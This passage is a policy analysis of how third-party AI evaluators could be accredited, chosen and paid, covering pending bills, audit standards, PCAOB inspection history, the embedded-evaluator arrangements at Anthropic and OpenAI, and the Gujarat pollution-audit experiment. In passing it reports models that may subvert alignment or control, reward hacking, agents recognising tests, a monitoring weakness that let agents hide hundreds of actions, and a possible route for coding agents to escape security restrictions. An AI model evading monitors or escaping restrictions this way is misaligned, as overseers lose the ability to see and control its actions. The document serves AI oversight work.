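| California AB 1405 | Enacted; register due by January 2029 | The same agency keeps the register, without a competence exam | No, but covered audits require a registered auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in January 2028 | No body named | Yes, every year |
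| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | CAISI's director | Yes, twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; last recorded in committee | An under secretary of commerce | Yes, twice a year for very large developers |

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

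*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on third-party auditing of frontier developers. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by allowing its emergency management agency to recognise federal requirements that are at least as strict as the state's. Developers could then comply with the federal requirements instead.

The same article argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would run the scheme. The objection applies even more strongly to the June draft, because CAISI was already short of money and had no permanent director. Under that draft, CAISI would also have licensed organisations that do the same work as its own staff, which Kalkar and colleagues advise against. The counterargument is that people who test frontier models are among the few who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one.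 A separate licensing office could borrow CAISI's testers to examine applicants but make the licensing decisions itself.

### What the available standards can check

An approving body in any of these schemes could draw on existing standards. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and openness about the work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish more general rules for laboratories and certifiers.

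| Standard | What it helps an outsider check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Whether the terms of an evaluation let the evaluator work independently | Whether the evaluator is skilled and the test is sound |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Whether a laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in defined tests | What counts as adequate proof that a new AI test works |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Whether an organisation can run fair proficiency tests | Which skills an AI evaluator should have to prove |
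| ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether a certifier is fit to audit companies' systems for managing AI | How any model behaves |
| AI Assurance Levels | How much an audit depends on the company's word | Whether the auditor chose the right tests |

AEF-1 is the easiest to use now, because an evaluator and a developer can write its conditions into a contract without waiting for a new institution. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend guidance by Conrad Stosz and colleagues (2025), under which people should not evaluate a developer if they or an immediate family member hold shares in it. This rule is simple to check, but it is much harder to write contract terms about friendship with the developer's staff or a shared view of which risks matter.

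ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard that most closely fits the work of model evaluators. Laboratories that test water or steel already use it, and accreditation covers specific tests rather than the whole laboratory. The standard also requires laboratories to validate the methods they develop. An assessor applying it to a cyber evaluator could ask how the evaluator knew that its practice network was closed to the internet, a check that would have been useful before the accidents of 2026.

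Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels for audits rather than for auditors. They also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them fails. A finding that assumed a certain safeguard was in place would expire on the day the developer removed it, whereas an ordinary annual certificate would remain in force.

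### A method can be followed perfectly and still be wrong

These standards are much better for checking that an evaluator worked carefully than for checking the validity of its tests, meaning whether they measure what they are meant to measure. An assessor visiting UK AISI could confirm that staff ran and recorded the Mythos Preview test correctly, but not that the score predicts whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

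Forensic science shows that a profession can certify practitioners for decades without establishing that their methods are valid. An American board has certified dentists in forensic work, including bite-mark comparison, since the 1970s. The certificates showed that the dentists were trained in the method, and many courts accepted their evidence. In 2016 the president's council of science advisers concluded that bite-mark comparison did not meet the scientific standard for validity.

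The quality of the test limits what accreditation can achieve by itself, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a test detects 60% of dangerous models when conducted perfectly, but careless evaluators spoil 20% of their tests, which then detect nothing. These evaluators catch 48% of dangerous models (0.6 × 0.8). If accreditation reduces the share of spoiled tests to 5%, they catch 57%, and even perfect evaluators would catch only 60%. With a better test that detects 80% of dangerous models, the careless evaluators would catch 64%.

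The obvious remedy is to validate tests before anyone relies on them. Kalkar and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. The Food and Drug Administration similarly expects data showing that a laboratory method suits its purpose. AI evaluators can do some of this. For example, they could add professional defenders to a simulated network and see whether models that compromised the undefended version still succeed, or check whether models rank the same on a quick benchmark as in a long, realistic exercise.

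Tests for catastrophic risks cannot be checked against real outcomes, because nobody will let a model help with a real pathogen to see whether the test predicted correctly. Models also change too quickly for long validation studies to keep up, and some agents appear to recognise when they are being tested. A method that worked on earlier models may fail on newer ones for reasons its users cannot see.

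Accreditation can still be useful because some claims hardly depend on validity. If a company promised to test every release and skipped two, its records will show it. Auditors have long checked records, access rights and whether a safety officer could really stop a launch. An accreditor could begin with that work and be franker about the claims that do depend on validity. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no validated method exists for the question they have been asked, which would be more informative than a score presented with confidence.

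There is also a case for requiring audits before measurement has matured. Malackowski and Malackowski describe a recurring sequence in which somebody learns to measure a new technology, a profession forms around the measurement, and markets begin to trust it. Their example is the Chicago laboratory that began testing electrical products in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings. Illinois has partly reversed this order, but compulsory audits may bring in the money and repeated practice that better measurement needs. They may also lead everybody to settle for whatever is easiest to audit.

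### Approval in stages

Kalkar and colleagues propose that approving bodies start with what they can verify now, which is technical expertise, knowledge of the subject and orderly working practices. Evaluators would also have to use validated methods as these become available. Requirements would depend on size, so a small evaluator might need clear protocols and declarations of interest where a large one would need a compliance department.

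Approval would also cover only defined subjects, so approval to judge AI tutors in classrooms would not extend to cyber capabilities. Several specialists could apply together if one of them took overall responsibility. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities. Customers could also use the endorsements to see what an evaluator had not shown it could do.

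The most direct check on an evaluator is a proficiency test, in which the examiner knows the right answer and the evaluator does not. For AI, an examiner can train a model to have a hidden flaw and test whether evaluators find it. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth could only query the model and failed, so the exercise tested the teams' access as well as their skill.

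One planted flaw is not enough to grade an evaluator. Suppose a good evaluator finds each flaw 80% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. In an exam with five flaws and a pass mark of four, the good evaluator would fail 26% of the time and the poor one would pass 19% of the time. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 14, those error rates fall to about 9% and 6%. Twenty convincing flaws would take a lot of work to build, and they would be useless once candidates learned what they were.

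Kalkar and colleagues propose hiding some of these cases in an evaluator's routine work, because people are more careful when they know they are being tested. This is harder with frontier models than with blood samples, because a laboratory can receive an extra vial without noticing, but an evaluator with six clients will wonder whether a seventh is a test. A developer would have to cooperate by supplying an altered version of its own model.

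Even a well-designed exam tests only for the kinds of flaw that the examiner thought of, so the approving body could also inspect evaluators' real work. It would review a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and those that attracted credible complaints, then accept the work, require corrections or reject it. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to repeat the analysis or the tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the approving body would bar the evaluator from taking new assignments.

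Approved methods can become outdated, and ordinary standards change slowly; ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. A useful provision in the Ohio bill would allow the state to withdraw an evaluator's licence because its methods had become obsolete, even if the evaluator had applied them correctly.

### What happened when America began inspecting auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the best-documented model for such a system. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom undermined confidence in a profession that largely reviewed itself. Audit firms must register with the board before they audit companies listed in the US. The board sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine them or revoke their registration. Inspections are annual for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least once every three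 years for smaller ones.

Public companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the SEC approves its budget, so a company cannot punish the board for a harsh inspection by withholding money. The fee pays only for the inspectors, but each company still pays its own auditor. If a similar body for AI cost $10 million a year, the upper estimate for California's register, five developers could fund it with $2 million each. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

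In 46% of the audits that the board reviewed in 2023, and 39% of those in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls. At the four largest American firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The accounts themselves may still have been accurate, and the rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. But inspectors found these serious gaps even though the auditors had licences, detailed standards and decades of practice, so a licence alone would be weak evidence that an AI audit was done well.

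There is reasonable evidence that inspections improve auditing. In a 2016 article, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the board could inspect with those in countries that barred its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in companies' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, so the inspections are more likely to have caused the difference. However, the additional warnings could partly reflect greater caution rather than better judgement.

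Inspection also reduced the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. The company audit market could function without those firms, but frontier evaluation had only six organisations with documented tests of unreleased models, so an inspector would have to be more willing to correct a weak evaluator than to expel it.

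Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from people who had worked at the board. They then revised some of the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Evaluators seeking accreditation would be similarly tempted to obtain an AI accreditor's secret proficiency tests, and the accreditor's staff would often know the evaluators personally.

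Independence from the government also has limits. The PCAOB is formally a non-profit, but in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate did not keep the provision. Kalkar and colleagues suggest insulating an AI accreditor from political change and government pay limits. A structure like the PCAOB's would help with pay, but Congress could still close the accreditor.

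The largest difference between financial auditing and AI evaluation is that accountants have agreed rules for measuring profit, and serious mistakes often surface later in corrected accounts or a bankruptcy. An inspector of AI evaluators would have neither advantage, but could still check whether the evidence in the file supports the conclusion in the report. The PCAOB's inspectors do the same for audits, and the check does not require anyone to know the true risk.

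### Which harms accreditation should cover

The dispute over scope is partly about which skills evaluators will develop. Illinois and the federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from the largest developers. The Illinois definition covers any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If approved evaluators can find paid work only in assessing catastrophic risks, they will hire biologists and hackers, and accreditors will learn to judge those specialists' methods.

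Kalkar and colleagues object that most organisations use AI built by somebody else and need to know how it will affect their customers and staff. They want approval to cover reliability, accessibility and the effects on work and services, and they want each finding to apply only to a particular version in a particular use. A good result for a model would then not automatically apply to a tutor or hiring tool that contains it.

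Defenders of the narrower scope can answer that experts are very scarce, a catastrophe cannot be undone, and banks, hospitals and employers already have regulators. Kalkar and colleagues partly agree, citing a survey whose respondents found independent verification most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was inadequate. Oversight of a hiring tool, for example, could be inadequate in a state whose labour regulator had no technical staff.

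The case for starting accreditation with everyday harms is stronger than the debate usually allows, because tests for them can be checked against outcomes. If a test predicts how often a hiring tool will reject qualified applicants, evaluators can soon compare the prediction with thousands of real decisions. They would learn which of their methods worked, and accreditors could require those methods. Catastrophic risks matter more per event, but tests for them may never be checked this way. An accreditor that started with both could offer firm approval for everyday harms and provisional approval for catastrophic risks.

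Approving evaluators separately for each subject removes much of the conflict over who may qualify, but lawmakers must still decide which evaluations to require and where the money goes. Evaluators of everyday systems also need information that their clients may not have. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about the agency's algorithm and could not give state auditors complete and timely records. An accredited evaluator would have had the same trouble unless the developer had been required to help.

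California's SB 813 is not limited to frontier models or catastrophic risks, and it directs the agency to consider how well an applicant can assess "an AI system or model in operation". The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may also consult consumer groups, unions and businesses that use AI, but the law does not guarantee them a place in the working groups.

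## Who chooses and pays evaluators, and who controls what they publish

An accredited evaluator can be competent and still depend on the company it judges. To measure that dependence, it helps to ask who selects the evaluator, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, and who can block publication. Control over any one of these may be enough to shape the result. For example, a company does not need to censor the report if it can pick a friendly evaluator. Even if it must accept a hostile one, it can still limit the evaluation to a subject where there is little to find.

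In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Each company chose all of its own evaluators. The terms on payment, scope and publication varied a good deal.

### The promises of September 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may act inside the company long before anyone outside can use it, and how much harm it does depends on how well the company monitors its models and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators seven weeks later, so it was also arguing for its own services, but the Hugging Face case supports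 its point.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators in a September essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and a pledge worded this way lets each company choose its auditor and negotiate all the other terms.

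### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
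3. Those in the top tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Since October, six of its staff have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may tell readers that it disagrees with them, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

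Reports differ on an important exception. NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as things METR cannot see, while UA.News lists them as things METR may have to leave out of its reports. An evaluator that has seen a model's architecture can take it into account, even if it may not describe it, instead of having to guess.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. By the earlier estimate, testing one developer's new models in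 four risk categories would take about ten specialists, not counting the work of reading incident reports. METR also lacks the legal right of access that bank examiners have and is there by invitation.

SecureBio has a much smaller role, in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Such a review can expose weak reasoning in the chapter, but is less likely to reveal a danger that Anthropic never examined. SecureBio also needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so if no review appears, outsiders will not know whether SecureBio is still working or Anthropic has refused permission.

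*Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Claude Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic disclosed no preliminary outside assessment of its non-public evidence on chemical and biological risks, even though the company's judgement of those risks relied largely on subjective evidence. The post recommends that an outsider see all the non-public data behind such a judgement, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. It cites SecureBio's work as a model.

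### The Accenture partnership

Anthropic's largest evaluation partner is Accenture, a consultancy. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators led by Faculty, an AI company Accenture had bought in March. The evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity "in this area".

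That averages $200 million a year from each company, more than twice UK AISI's budget. The money may not all go toward evaluating Anthropic, because Accenture's announcement describes it as investment in AI safety, which could include much besides embedded evaluation. Both figures are also expected amounts.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even a fee of $200 million a year would be only 0.3% of its revenue. Losing Anthropic as a client would therefore hurt Accenture's finances far less than those of a small non-profit.

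Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that the two companies formed a partnership in 2025 to bring Claude models into the work of Accenture's clients. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore damage a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture could meet the second criterion because it is so large, and still have a strong reason to want Claude to do well.

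### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the four organisations may receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk to some of the researchers responsible.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. They will assess four claims:

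- Training did not encourage such subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

The claims back one another up, because a good test might still reveal subversion that training had encouraged, and monitoring might catch the model in use if the test failed. Apollo will be able to query unfinished versions of models and see records of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including the rewards and the models' available written reasoning. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

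METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring system. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

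Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. It will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible sale at that price would give any evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

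| Evaluator and host | Who pays | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Risks, incidents and practices | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not confirmed | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | More limited rights than METR's |
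| Apollo at OpenAI | Not confirmed | Four claims about agreed models and periods | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, from its own funds | One training run, then monitoring | Not confirmed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not confirmed | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Will report to the public; detailed terms not confirmed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not confirmed | Training runs | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

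### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The four agreements give evaluators much less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluation team. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements confirm many of the restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

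The rules on conversations may be the most damaging restriction. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which would discourage an employee who wanted to raise a concern privately. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

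In reply, OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Formal standards do not exist, but OpenAI had two detailed proposals to work from, one from the AI Evaluator Forum in September and one from METR in October. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being forced to, but concludes, it seems correctly, that the company has not met Altman's commitment.

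The new terms do improve on an earlier pilot, since Apollo can at least tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their computers never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

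### Trade secrets

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. They worried especially that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, who could benefit greatly from knowing how a competitor trains its models.

Evaluators can also be easier to attack than the companies they evaluate. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Such risks give companies a fair case for controlling how evaluators handle secret material, but a weaker case for controlling their conclusions. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which protect secrets without changing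 what an evaluator may conclude.

Deciding what to publish is hardest when evidence is both secret and essential. For example, a record of which behaviour a company rewarded in training could help a competitor, but it is also the best evidence of whether training encouraged deception. An evaluator can often withhold the evidence and publish the conclusion, stating that it relies on material the public cannot see. Readers then know that they have to trust the evaluator.

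METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the company had not published in full. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence. It had no specific redactions to comment on, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Outside readers may therefore be unable to check much of a report even when nothing in it is redacted.

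Delaying a report can have much the same effect as blocking it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for security flaws, because publishing them early would help attackers. But the 90-day delay common for software vulnerabilities is longer than the usual gap between models, so a report could appear after the next model is released. A fixed deadline, with extensions only for flaws that remain dangerous, would protect users without letting a company delay a report until interest in it has faded.

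### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the day of the Accenture announcement. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as senior staff of organisations that sell or provide evaluations. The signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control. They should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings.
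- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
- Evaluators should have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
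- They should have the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' or other outsiders' data need protection.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions on access and publication. Accenture's arrangement does not meet the condition on commercial business, because Accenture already had a broader partnership with Anthropic. OpenAI does better on variety, since its four organisations examine fairly different questions, but its limits on access and conversations are incompatible with the last condition.

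Transluce's chief executive signed the letter. Two months later, Transluce accepted a pilot in which, according to Mother Jones, it has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. An evaluator that insists on every condition may get no access, and the developer can then invite a less demanding one. Evaluators would have more leverage if they agreed to refuse the same terms, but the letter does not bind them to do so.

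### Results by December

The embedded teams had produced little by early December, mainly because most had only just begun. If Transluce's six weeks began when OpenAI announced them, they would end in late December, and Apollo's four months would run until at least mid-March 2027. By 23 November METR had listed no separate report from its team inside Anthropic. On 20 October and 5 November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it has reviewed such reports since 2025, so these reviews do not show what the new access adds.

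The summer pilot at OpenAI better shows what inside access can achieve. In three weeks, two researchers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

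Lack of time can limit what evaluators establish, as it did in an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and an outside researcher spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting plants there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 plants to a different system for two years, while the rest continued as before (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting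 Firms*, 2013).

The new system changed several things together:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, which did not depend on the plant's goodwill.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

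Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from better firms.

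A simple model shows why these changes would work. Let *p* be the amount by which a harsh report raises the auditor's chance of losing the client, *V* the value of that client's future business, *q* the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and *R* the amount the auditor would lose if exposed. Softening the report pays if *pV* is greater than *qR*. With invented figures of 30% for *p*, $2 million for *V* and $5 million for *R*, it pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 12%. Random assignment and central payment reduce *p* almost to zero, while repeated measurements increase *q*.

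In frontier evaluation *q* is probably low, since few people can repeat a test on an unreleased model and a false reassurance may never be discovered. Reducing *p* is therefore more important. Refusing payment from developers reduces it only partly. METR takes no fee, but its work depends on access, so a developer could still harm it badly by no longer inviting it.

The Gujarat system would be difficult to copy for AI evaluation. Any trained technician can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's behavior was intentionally deceptive. Gujarat also had many similar auditors to assign at random, whereas AI evaluators specialize, and an expert in pathogens cannot replace an expert in network intrusion. The Gujarat reports went to a regulator that could punish polluters, which helps explain why the plants reduced their pollution.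 The experiment also introduced central payment together with random assignment and repeated measurements, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve without the other two.

In a modified version, an outside body could randomly choose one of two or three qualified specialists for each risk, pay that specialist from a common fund and have another evaluator repeat some of the tests. Developers would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.

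### Four ways to pay

| Source of money | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer being evaluated | Pays quickly and can afford thorough work | Can punish a harsh report by choosing someone else |
| Government | The evaluator needs no commercial client | Budgets, priorities and leaders change with politics |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator can refuse the developer's money | A few donors can decide which risks receive attention |
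| A pooled fee from developers | No single company can cut off an evaluator | Whoever runs the pool gains the power to choose |

Having the developer pay the evaluator is the easiest arrangement, but it gives the evaluator a financial conflict of interest, similar to the one in credit ratings, and lets the developer choose its evaluator. The conflict is smaller when the evaluator has many other clients, as Accenture does. A fixed fee paid in advance would prevent the developer from withholding money after a bad result, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract.

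Government money removes that pressure, but political support can be unreliable, as CAISI's small budget and frequent changes of leadership show. Even a government-funded institute needs developers' goodwill if it relies on voluntary access.

METR has been able to refuse payment for its risk assessments because donors fund it, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. At $350,000 a year per person, a team of six costs $2.1 million a year, so $71 million could keep a team inside each of five developers for almost seven years if METR spent it on nothing else. Few evaluators can raise so much. Donors who care mainly about catastrophes may not pay for tests of hiring software. Some donors may also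 hold shares in AI companies, so evaluators should disclose who funds them.

A pooled fee comes closest to the Gujarat system and to the compulsory fee that funds the PCAOB. Anthropic would prefer pooled or state funding in the long term. However, a pool that the developers controlled jointly could favour evaluators whom none of them found troublesome. The fee should therefore be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years, and the people who award the work should not come from the companies. They should also publish their reasons for choosing an evaluator, because otherwise they would be making the choice in the developers' place, out of public view.

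The fee could be modest. Placing three teams of six inside each of five developers would cost $31.5 million a year, or $6.3 million per developer, which is about 3% of the annual investment that Anthropic expects to make alongside Accenture. It would be much harder to find 90 qualified people and to persuade the developers to let someone else choose them.
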